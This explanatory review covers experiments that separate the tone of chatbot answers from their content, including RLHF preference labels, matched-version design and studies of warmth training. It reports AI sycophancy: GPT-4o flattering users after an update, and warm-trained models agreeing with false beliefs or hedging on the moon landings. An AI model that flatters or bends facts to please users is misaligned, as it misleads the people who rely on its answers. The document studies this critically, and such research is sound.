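# Experiments that change the tone of an answer and keep its content fixed

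## Why tone has to be varied on purpose

In experiments on the tone of AI answers, researchers show people the same information in different tones and measure how their judgments change. Tone is the emotional and social manner of an answer, such as warm, neutral or cold. Content is its claims, advice, reasons and expressed certainty. Researchers run these experiments because companies train and test chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters may reward an answer for sounding kind when they are supposed to judge whether it is right.

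Suppose someone leaves cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks a chatbot whether it is still safe to eat. Here are three invented replies.

- Warm: "Oh, what a shame, and it's such an easy thing to forget! Please throw the rice out. Some bacteria survive cooking, grow at room temperature and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy."
- Neutral: "Throw the rice out. Some bacteria survive cooking, grow at room temperature and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy."
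- Cold: "That was careless. Throw the rice out. Some bacteria survive cooking, grow at room temperature and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy."

Texts like these, which carry the same content in different tones, are matched versions. One question together with its matched versions makes up an item. Would people judge the three replies differently, and by how much? They might trust the warm one more, or be likelier to throw out the rice after reading it. They might even think it more accurate, which would be odd, since the sentence about bacteria is the same in all three. (The match is imperfect: the warm reply has 35 words to the neutral reply's 22, and a strict reader could object that "an easy thing to forget" is itself a claim.)

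### How a liking for warmth reaches the model

A preference label is a record of which answer a rater chose, or how highly the rater scored it. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a query with two candidate answers and pick one. Developers fit a reward model to the choices, so that any answer gets a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The standard assumption about the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

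$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. If raters picked the warm rice reply over the neutral one 60% of the time (an invented figure), the fitted gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because a bare preference label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer, this gap would have the same effect in training as a 0.41 gap earned by a correct fact.

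*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen and rejected answers in one preference dataset and found slightly more joy and love in the chosen ones and marginally more anger in the rejected ones. Overall sentiment scores barely differed, and the chosen answers were also a little longer, so this is only weak evidence that raters prefer warmth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other superficial preferences among the common errors in preference data, including that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong.

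After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company began rolling it back three days later. The case is good evidence that training on user ratings can make a model more eager to please, but poor evidence about tone by itself, because a model that urges impulsive actions has changed its advice as well as its manner.

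Developers also choose warmth deliberately. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites OpenAI's release note for GPT-5.1, which advertised a model "warmer by default". A company making that choice would want to know how warmth affects users' judgment.

### What existing answers cannot tell

The easy way to study tone is to collect answers that people have already rated, sort them by tone and compare the ratings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) did this with votes from a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. A language model sorted the answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a clear preference for cheerfulness.

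But very negative answers beat neutral ones too, 54% of the time. The Arena team suspects this is because some users asked for a negative answer, with prompts like "Roast me", and got one. In those conversations the request determined both the tone and the vote. The 64% could have a similar explanation, since models that developers have tuned to be cheerful may also be better models. A confound is anything that varies with tone and could itself explain the difference in votes. A regression can adjust for measured confounds. When LMArena added length and formatting, the coefficient on very positive tone fell by about a third, from 0.042 to 0.029. But nobody can measure every confound, which is why LMArena calls its analysis observational. The Arena team said, when writing about an earlier analysis of style, that it hoped to run randomized trials.

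The best-known comparison of this kind comes from medicine. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. They put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three licensed health professionals read each question with the physician's reply and the chatbot's, in random order and without author names, and said which was better. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, the chatbot scored 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians scored 3.26 and 2.15.

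The replies differed in too many ways to conclude that the chatbot won on bedside manner. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and when Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of physician replies, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. The advice also differed. A physician told a person who had splashed bleach in one eye that things would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry, told the person to rinse for at least 15 minutes and listed the symptoms that call for a doctor, but gave no phone number. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, but the reason could have been the apology or the instruction to rinse for at least 15 minutes.

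Individual cases do not settle whether warmth drives preference. For a question about a head injury, the evaluators scored the physician's information higher than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33) but unanimously preferred the chatbot, whose empathy score was twice as high. Warmth seems to explain that preference. But for a question about a lingering cough, the chatbot scored higher on both quality and empathy, and two of the three evaluators still preferred the physician.

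Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy, that nobody checked accuracy separately, and that the evaluators were coauthors of the paper. The evaluators may also have recognized which answers came from the chatbot, even with the names removed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a later comparison on questions about medication, three evaluators each judged whether 70 chatbot replies came from an AI and were right 209 times out of 210. Physicians did better than the chatbot in that study, although their replies were again much shorter.

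More comparisons of AI and human replies would not isolate the effect of tone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, cite a systematic review of 15 such comparisons; the pooled results of 13 favour AI on perceived empathy. Newer chatbots widen the gap on nearly everything at once. When *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with physicians' replies on Reddit, the physicians drew more negative ratings in nine of ten domains. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked the chatbot to roughly match the word count of the human reply, which controls for length but still lets the chatbot give different advice.

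### The tone effect

A little notation makes the problem exact. For rater $i$ and item $j$, let $Y_{ij}(\text{warm})$ be the rating that this person would give after reading the warm version, and $Y_{ij}(\text{neutral})$ the rating after reading the neutral one. The effect of warmth on this person's judgment of this item is

$$Y_{ij}(\text{warm}) - Y_{ij}(\text{neutral}).$$

Nobody can observe both terms cleanly. A rater who has read the warm reply about the rice already knows about the toxin when the neutral reply arrives, and may have guessed the purpose of the study. So researchers give up on the individual difference and estimate its average over raters and items, which is the tone effect:

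$$\tau = E[\,Y(\text{warm}) - Y(\text{neutral})\,]$$

If raters are randomly assigned to see one version or the other, the two groups differ only by chance in taste, knowledge and mood, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the tone effect, $\tau$. In a hypothetical experiment where 200 raters rate the warm replies 4.1 on average and another 200 rate the neutral versions 3.8, the estimated effect is 0.3 points.

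Without the coin flip, the same subtraction picks up an extra term. The difference between the average rating of answers that happened to be warm and the average rating of answers that happened to be neutral equals the effect of warmth on the warm answers plus

$$E[Y(\text{neutral}) \mid \text{answer was warm}] - E[Y(\text{neutral}) \mid \text{answer was neutral}].$$

This term is the advantage that the warm answers would have kept if someone had rewritten them in a neutral tone. Without any "I'm sorry to hear that", the chatbot's replies to the 195 patients would still have been several times as long as the physicians' and would still have listed the warning signs. The ratings that Ayers and colleagues collected cannot show whether this remaining advantage accounts for most of the gap in quality ratings or little of it.

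Because $\tau$ is an average, it can be near zero even when warmth pleases some raters and irritates others. The effect of coldness, $Y(\text{cold}) - Y(\text{neutral})$, is a separate quantity. The main reason to include a neutral version is that comparing only warm with cold doesn't show whether warmth raised the ratings or coldness lowered them.

### Changing only the label

Psychologists have used this logic to test how changing only the stated author of a text affects readers' judgments of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four medical exchanges and attributed the advice to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Each participant saw only one of these attributions (a between-subjects design). In the first of the two experiments, the AI label lowered ratings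 of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but did not change ratings of comprehensibility. Because every participant read the same words, differences in wording can't have caused the lower ratings.

In a within-subjects design each participant sees every condition, which cancels out differences between generous and harsh raters but lets one condition affect responses to the next. *Human or machine?* had participants score translations under both AI and human labels. Translations with the AI label averaged 12.35 out of 15, and those with the human label averaged 13.67.

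The label effect has appeared in repeated studies. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found across nine studies with 6,282 participants that people rated AI-written replies to their emotional experiences as more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with a newer model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The label can also affect how much people change their beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a chatbot with the same prompt lowered people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by 5.88 percentage points more when they thought they were talking to a human.

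This bears on how to run a tone experiment, though none of it measures tone. Researchers should tell every rater the same thing about who wrote the answer. If they say nothing, raters will guess, and a warm sentence may change their guess.

*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) added a line under a nutrition text saying that ChatGPT had written it, and found no effect on ratings. Participants were also asked whether the text had named a source, and only 41.5% of those who had been shown the line knew that it named an AI. This question is a manipulation check, which measures whether people noticed the difference the experimenter meant to create. Most did not, so the null result is weak evidence about what people think of AI-written advice. A tone experiment would fail in the same way if raters did not notice that the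 warm version was warmer.

A crossed design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, used one to show that an "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, applied the idea to the physician comparison. They took 65 of the original 195 questions and crossed the actual author of the reply with the author that participants believed in. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The mean empathy ratings were:

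| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's text scored about one point higher under either label, and the label "physician" added at most about a third of a point to either text. There was no sign of an interaction between the two effects. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern. An earlier experiment, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), also found that AI messages made recipients feel more heard, and that learning an AI had written them reduced this effect.

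One weakness of Ruben and colleagues' study is that its exclusions may have left the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The study recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, named the stated author correctly and summarized the question accurately. Of those, 978 had read the physician label and 476 the chatbot label, and the exclusions may have caused some of that imbalance.

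The study cannot isolate the effect of tone. The difference between the columns comes from the label, while the difference between the rows comes from everything in the text. Eleven research assistants scored the replies on 13 features without knowing who had written them. They found more validation and reassurance in the chatbot's replies, but also more biomedical information, clearer structure and more encouragement to follow up. The largest difference was that the physicians sounded rushed. To measure the effect of sympathy alone, someone has to rewrite the tone of one of these replies and keep the medical information, structure and advice the same.

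## Deciding what counts as tone and what counts as content

Before researchers rewrite a reply in another tone, they have to decide which of its words may change. This is hard because people often express kindness by making claims, such as that a fear is reasonable or that everything will turn out well. Adding such a claim makes a reply warmer, but it also adds content.

A workable procedure is to check what a reader could learn from each phrase that would differ between two versions. A phrase is content if it could tell the reader something about the world, whether the user is correct or acted well, or how certain the speaker is. Content belongs in every version or in none, while any other phrase is tone and may vary. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the phrase could be false, as "You caught this early" could be and "Hi there!" could not.

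Here is how the usual cues fare, with invented examples:

| Cue | Example | What a reader could learn | Treat as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hi there!" | Nothing | Tone |
| Praise | "Good thinking!" | The user reasoned well | Content |
| Acknowledged feeling | "That sounds stressful." | Nothing, if the user mentioned stress | Usually tone |
| Reassurance | "You'll be fine." | The risk is low | Content |
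| Emoji | A heart, or a warning sign | Nothing from the heart; danger from the warning sign | Depends on the emoji |
| Offer of further help | "Ask me anything else." | Nothing | Tone |
| Bluntness | Leaving out "please" | Nothing, if the advice is equally firm | Tone |
| No acknowledgement | Going straight to the advice | Usually nothing | Usually tone |
| Criticism | "That was careless." | The user acted badly | Content |

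The cold reply about the rice fails this test because "That was careless" judges the user. Without that sentence, the cold reply is identical to the neutral one. The warm reply fails too, because "such an easy thing to forget" excuses the user. Coldness is generally harder to isolate than warmth, because an answer that goes straight to the advice already sounds almost cold. A researcher can make the tone a little colder with a weary opening ("All right, the rice."), or can keep the criticism and admit that the cold version also changes the content.

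Leaving something out can also convey a judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel, and found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Someone who asks about rice doesn't expect a judgment of their character, so a reply that omits one doesn't imply approval. Researchers therefore need to apply the test to each item rather than to a general list of phrases.

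### Phrases that do both jobs

"You are right to worry" acknowledges a feeling and endorses it. In the rice example, the endorsement adds little because every version already describes the toxin. If the user were worried about something harmless, the same words would be false. "I can see this is worrying you" acknowledges the feeling without endorsing it.

"Great question" usually counts as tone, because it praises the person for asking and the reader learns almost nothing about the answer from it. It counts as content when the question has a mistaken premise. If someone asks how long to microwave rice to destroy the toxin in it, "Great question!" suggests that some length of time would work, when none would.

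"This is nothing to fear" is a claim about risk, however gentle it sounds. The neutral version needs an equally strong claim, such as "There is no danger." If it used "The risk is low" instead, a difference in ratings might come from the weaker claim rather than the tone.

Hedges cause the most trouble because English speakers use the same words to be polite and to express doubt. "You might want to throw the rice out" is gentler than "Throw the rice out", but a reader could take it as optional. Certainty counts as content, so words like "might", "probably", "I think", "definitely" and "obviously" should stay the same across versions. A writer can still soften the instruction without making it sound optional, as in "I'm sorry to say you need to throw the rice out."

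When a phrase conveys both tone and content and nobody can separate the two, a researcher can cut the phrase from every version or state its claim plainly in every version. If they want to study the phrase itself, they can make it a separate factor in a crossed design. A study of reassurance, for example, could use warm and neutral answers, each with and without "you'll be fine".

### What readers infer from the manner

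Readers may draw different conclusions even from perfectly matched versions. They might take a chatty reply for the work of an amateur, or suspect that a flattering one is a sales pitch. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) analysed this problem in political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They asked 3,080 Americans about using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the description called the country a democracy. Respondents told it was a democracy were also more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Lower support for an attack could therefore reflect any of these beliefs.

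Two versions are information equivalent when they leave such background beliefs unchanged. If $B_i(\text{warm})$ stands for what reader $i$ believes about the speaker and the situation after the warm version, the condition is

$$B_i(\text{warm}) = B_i(\text{neutral}) \quad \text{for every reader } i.$$

Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the inferences come from the reading itself.

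Whether a violation matters depends on the question. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of how information is presented from the effect of holding one belief while other beliefs stay fixed. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot warmer wants to know the effect of the presentation. If warmth makes the chatbot seem less expert to participants, customers will draw the same conclusion, so the resulting loss of trust is part of the tone effect. A developer who wants to know how much warmth inflates preference labels is also asking about presentation. But a psychologist who asks whether people trust a speaker more because they feel cared for needs beliefs about expertise to stay fixed, so the same inference would confound the comparison.

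Inferences that arise only in the experiment would mislead the company as well. In the label effect, for example, raters who have to guess whether a person or a chatbot wrote the replies may credit the warm ones to a person and score them higher, but the company's customers know they are using a chatbot.

Readers' inferences about danger need special care. Readers of a cheerful reply may conclude that old rice is only slightly risky, even though every version describes the toxin in the same words. If the rest of the content matches too, this is an effect of tone that a company should want to know about. But if the warm version also contains a phrase like "no big deal", the conclusion comes from the content.

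To detect such inferences, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about beliefs that the factor under study should not affect. A tone experiment could ask who the reader thinks wrote the reply, how much the writer knows and how dangerous the rice is. Dafoe and colleagues also compared three remedies:

- Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help.
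- Stating background details reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Telling all raters the same thing about who wrote the replies is a remedy of this kind.
- Describing a chance event that determined the factor worked best. In their scenario, an assassin's shot either killed the president, after which the army took over, or only wounded him, and the democracy survived.

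Researchers could build chance into a tone experiment by telling raters that the chatbot's manner is set at random. Raters would have less reason to read a motive into the warmth, but they would also start watching for warmth. A lottery also doesn't always work. When Dafoe and colleagues described a firm that allocated childcare places by lottery, winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm, perhaps because the winners assumed there were more places.

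Inferences about a speaker's motive may change what people think of the speaker more than they change the speaker's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants' belief that they had been right in the conflict fell by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because 0.08 is close to 0.11. The confidence interval for the fall in belief also extends to 0.19, so the data don't rule out an effect of 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the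 smallest effect of interest. Still, the result is a good reason to measure opinions of the speaker separately from opinions about the subject under discussion.

### One cue or a bundle

A warm version usually contains several cues at once, and the measured effect belongs to the whole bundle. Let $Y(g,a)$ be the average rating of a reply with or without a greeting ($g = 1$ or $0$) and with or without an acknowledged feeling ($a = 1$ or $0$). The effect of the bundle is then

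$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)] + I,$$

where $I$ is the interaction, or the amount by which the two cues together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, the plain reply scores 3.8, the greeting alone raises it to 3.9 and the acknowledgement alone raises it to 4.0, but the reply with both scores only 3.9 because it seems overdone. The bundle effect is 0.1 and the interaction is −0.2. A researcher who tested only the bundle would miss that the acknowledgement works better by itself.

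Testing all the warm cues together makes sense when the question is about their combined effect, as with a chatbot's "friendly" setting, but it can't show which phrase a developer should remove. Testing every combination of six cues would take 64 versions of each answer, so a smaller design compares the full warm version with copies that each lack one cue. This shows what each cue adds when the others are present, which may differ from what it does alone.

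### Compliments and agreement

Praise and agreement tend to occur together in flattering chatbots, and two research groups have tried to separate them. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They gave the chatbot either a complimentary or a neutral demeanor, and crossed this with its stance. The adaptive chatbot opened with a balanced overview and then argued for whatever view the user expressed. The consistent chatbot kept giving both sides. Afterwards participants rated, on seven-point scales, whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please, and Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a score for authenticity:

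| | Consistent stance | Adaptive stance |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the user's view made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic (a drop of 0.48, top row) and the neutral one more authentic (a rise of 0.38, bottom row). The difference between these changes was statistically significant, though not by much (interaction F(1, 217) = 4.58, p = .033). With standard errors of about 0.2 on each mean, neither change is clearly different from zero by itself.

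Sun and Wang report that demeanor changed the effect of stance on trust indirectly, through authenticity. The confidence interval for this indirect effect excluded zero for belief in the chatbot's competence, emotional trust and willingness to use it again. For competence, the interval ran from −0.37 to −0.01. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked the chatbot for any reason might have rated it lower on both.

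The larger problem is that Sun and Wang treated some content as tone. They define stance as what the chatbot says and demeanor as how it says it, but they include praise and validation in the complimentary demeanor. The instructions for that demeanor even suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which is a statement of agreement. So the complimentary chatbot agreed with people even when its stance was supposed to stay balanced, and when its stance was adaptive, it agreed through both stance and demeanor. Participants may have been reacting mainly to too much agreement rather than to warmth. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral chatbot was also more formal, and they did not standardize the length of the conversations.

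It is also unclear how strongly participants noticed the difference in demeanor. On a scale that combined words such as "warm", "affirmative" and "polite", the complimentary chatbot averaged 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap of 0.16 as significant, but with standard errors of 0.11 it would not normally be significant, so one of these figures may be a misprint. In an earlier pretest the gap was 0.70.

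### The friendly and the machine-like reply

Cheng and colleagues came closer to separating tone from content because they fixed the replies in advance. They studied sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user. They took four quarrels from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had disagreed. For each quarrel, GPT-4o wrote a sycophantic reply and a critical one, each in both a machine-like and a friendly style. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the poster and read one reply.

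The verdict mattered far more than the style. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the full estimates. In the machine-like style, a sycophantic reply raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologize or make amends by 1.34. The coefficient for friendly style was 0.15 for being in the right (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47) and 0.12 for making amends (−0.18 to 0.43). Neither interaction between style and sycophancy was significant. The intervals are compatible with a style effect of almost half a point, which would still be much smaller than the effect of the verdict.

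Style had more to do with what people thought of the chatbot. The preprint lists a main effect of friendliness on moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity, of 0.41 (0.04 to 0.78), and an interaction with sycophancy of −0.63 (−1.16 to −0.10). "Main effect" is a misleading name here. Judging by the group means, 0.41 is the effect of friendliness in the critical replies only. In the sycophantic replies the effect is 0.41 − 0.63, or −0.22, and the average over both kinds is only about 0.1. The same arithmetic allows a comparison with Sun and Wang. Each figure below is the score for the warm version minus the score for the neutral one:

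| Study and outcome | Reply critical or balanced | Reply agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang: authenticity | +0.32 | −0.54 |
| Cheng and colleagues: moral trust | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| Cheng and colleagues: would use again | +0.23 | −0.34 |
| Cheng and colleagues: user in the right | +0.15 | +0.08 |

In both studies, warmth improved opinions of a chatbot that challenged the user or gave both sides, and harmed opinions of one that agreed. This fits the idea that people grow suspicious when a chatbot both flatters and agrees with them. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the numbers for the second study changed between the preprint and the version published in *Science*. In the *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, and only the interaction on moral trust remained significant. That interaction is given as −0.57, with an interval from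 −1.14 to almost exactly zero. In the preprint, those figures are for willingness to use the chatbot again, so the article probably attached them to the wrong outcome.

The replies also differed in content, although Cheng and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to keep it the same. In one quarrel, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy to his family three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the machine-like critical reply, his conduct "demonstrates a lack of consideration". In the friendly one, the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive" and he probably meant no harm. The friendly sycophantic reply adds "definitely" to the verdict that he was not in the wrong. These differences change the judgment of the user and the certainty expressed, so the gain of 0.41 in moral trust could come from milder criticism. The same flaw makes the small effect on users' belief that they were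 right more convincing, because a gentler verdict should have strengthened that belief and the friendly replies barely did so.

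## Writing the matched versions

When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for friendly and machine-like replies with the same content, the friendly ones came back with milder criticism. How often such slips occur, and how easily a researcher can spot them, depends on how the researcher produces the versions. There are five common methods:

| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
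| Writing every version by hand | Whatever the writer takes care to keep | Skilled time for each item | Kind phrases that add claims |
| Adding fixed tone blocks to an unchanged core | Every word of the core | Very low | Blocks that don't suit the question |
| Rewriting one source answer with a language model | Most claims, if someone checks | Low, plus checking time | Lost hedges and small additions |
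| Prompting a model to answer afresh in a persona | Only the question | Very low | Different facts, advice and length |
| Training separate warm and cold models | Only the question | High: training data and computing time | Different facts and different error rates |

### Starting from a finished answer

Writing all the versions by hand gives the writer control over every word, but it is practical for a dozen items, not several hundred. The main danger is that the writer adds a claim to one version without noticing, like "such an easy thing to forget" in the warm reply about the rice. And if one person writes every warm version, the study measures the effect of that person's idea of warmth.

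Tone blocks are fixed phrases, such as a greeting or a closing offer of help, that a researcher adds to an answer without changing the rest. The researcher doesn't have to check the rest for lost facts, but the same block rarely suits every question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people used a chatbot while answering six factual questions. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. One question asked which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025, but no firm had. Praising that question suggests that its false premise is true, so the praise adds content. Cold blocks are also hard to write without criticizing the user.

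Yazan and colleagues combined blocks with rewriting. They sampled neutral answers from GPT-4.1 and had the warm chatbot rewrite those instead of answering the questions again, so that only the style would differ. (Participants could then keep chatting, and from that point each chatbot composed its own replies.)

Rewriting can change the tone of every sentence, which reads more naturally than adding a friendly greeting to a dry paragraph, but the model may also change the claims. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a language model rewrite claims from scientific papers and told it to preserve their meaning. Four researchers judged the rewrites of 282 claims and found 81.8% consistent with the original. An instruction to sound cautious turned "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%". Instructions to sound cautious or convincing encourage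 the model to change how certain a claim is, so a carefully written tone prompt would probably preserve more claims. Still, most answers contain several claims. If each claim had an independent 18% chance of changing, only 37% of answers with five claims would keep all five unchanged.

A model can change the content of a text even when told to correct only the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". The corrected version reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's advice on improving the essay, which may have led them to change the argument.

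### Training a model to be warm

The other two methods do not use a source answer. The researcher either gives a model a persona or trains one model to be warm and another to be cold, then asks each the same question. Each model writes its own answer, so the facts can differ between answers.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much matched answers differ in content. The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, balanced across six kinds of request, from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had made public. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune, or train further, 2024 versions of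 five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o). Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions. They required GPT-4o to keep all factual details and avoid emojis, but also to provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and validate the user's feelings. Reassurance is content, so models trained on the rewrites probably learned more than a tone.

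Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model on 1,625 questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of the grades. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise, estimated by a regression across all models and tasks, was 7.43 points. The warm answers were also shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the estimate only to 6.99. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of the four task averages, so it must come from particular models and conditions.

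To test whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones, significantly so in 79% of the conditions. This suggests that warmth did the damage, though Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

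*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example of content changing along with tone. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, an original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model replied that there were lots of differing opinions. If a tone experiment used these two answers, a rater who preferred the original might dislike the warmth or might know that the landings happened.

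### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues had never trained a model on the conversations with their original replies, so Shi and colleagues added that control. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One copy of each model learned from the original replies, another from warm rewrites, and another from rewrites whose tone suited the request. These are the scores on four of their eleven tests, as percentages averaged over the three models:

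| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| MASK (honesty) | 50 | 46 | 55 |

On the first three tests, warm training lowered scores by an average of 5 to 7 points, close to the drop Ibrahim and colleagues found. But training on the original replies lowered them just as much. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which mostly ask single questions. The results also varied a good deal between models. On TriviaQA, two of the models scored 4 points lower after warm training than after training on the original replies, while the third scored 9 points higher.

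Both studies found that warm-trained models are less accurate than the models they started from, but their explanations differ, and each study lacks the other's control. If training on the conversations alone reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and mostly they didn't. Learning to be concise may have helped the cold models enough to offset the loss. Another possible explanation is that Shi and colleagues trained their models harder, with about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for the open models. An experiment with original, warm and cold replies in the same training setup could settle this.

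The second paper's title also overstates its results. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, and warm training left most scores within a few points of where they had started. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, fell for all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Of the models trained to fit their tone to the request, two lost 8 and 6 points and one gained 20. The experiment had no control with an unchanged tone, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to warmth, but the results give no reason to rule warmth out.

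Both studies measure the accuracy of models. Human raters scored how warm or empathetic the answers sounded, but neither study measured whether readers preferred, trusted or relied on the warm answers.

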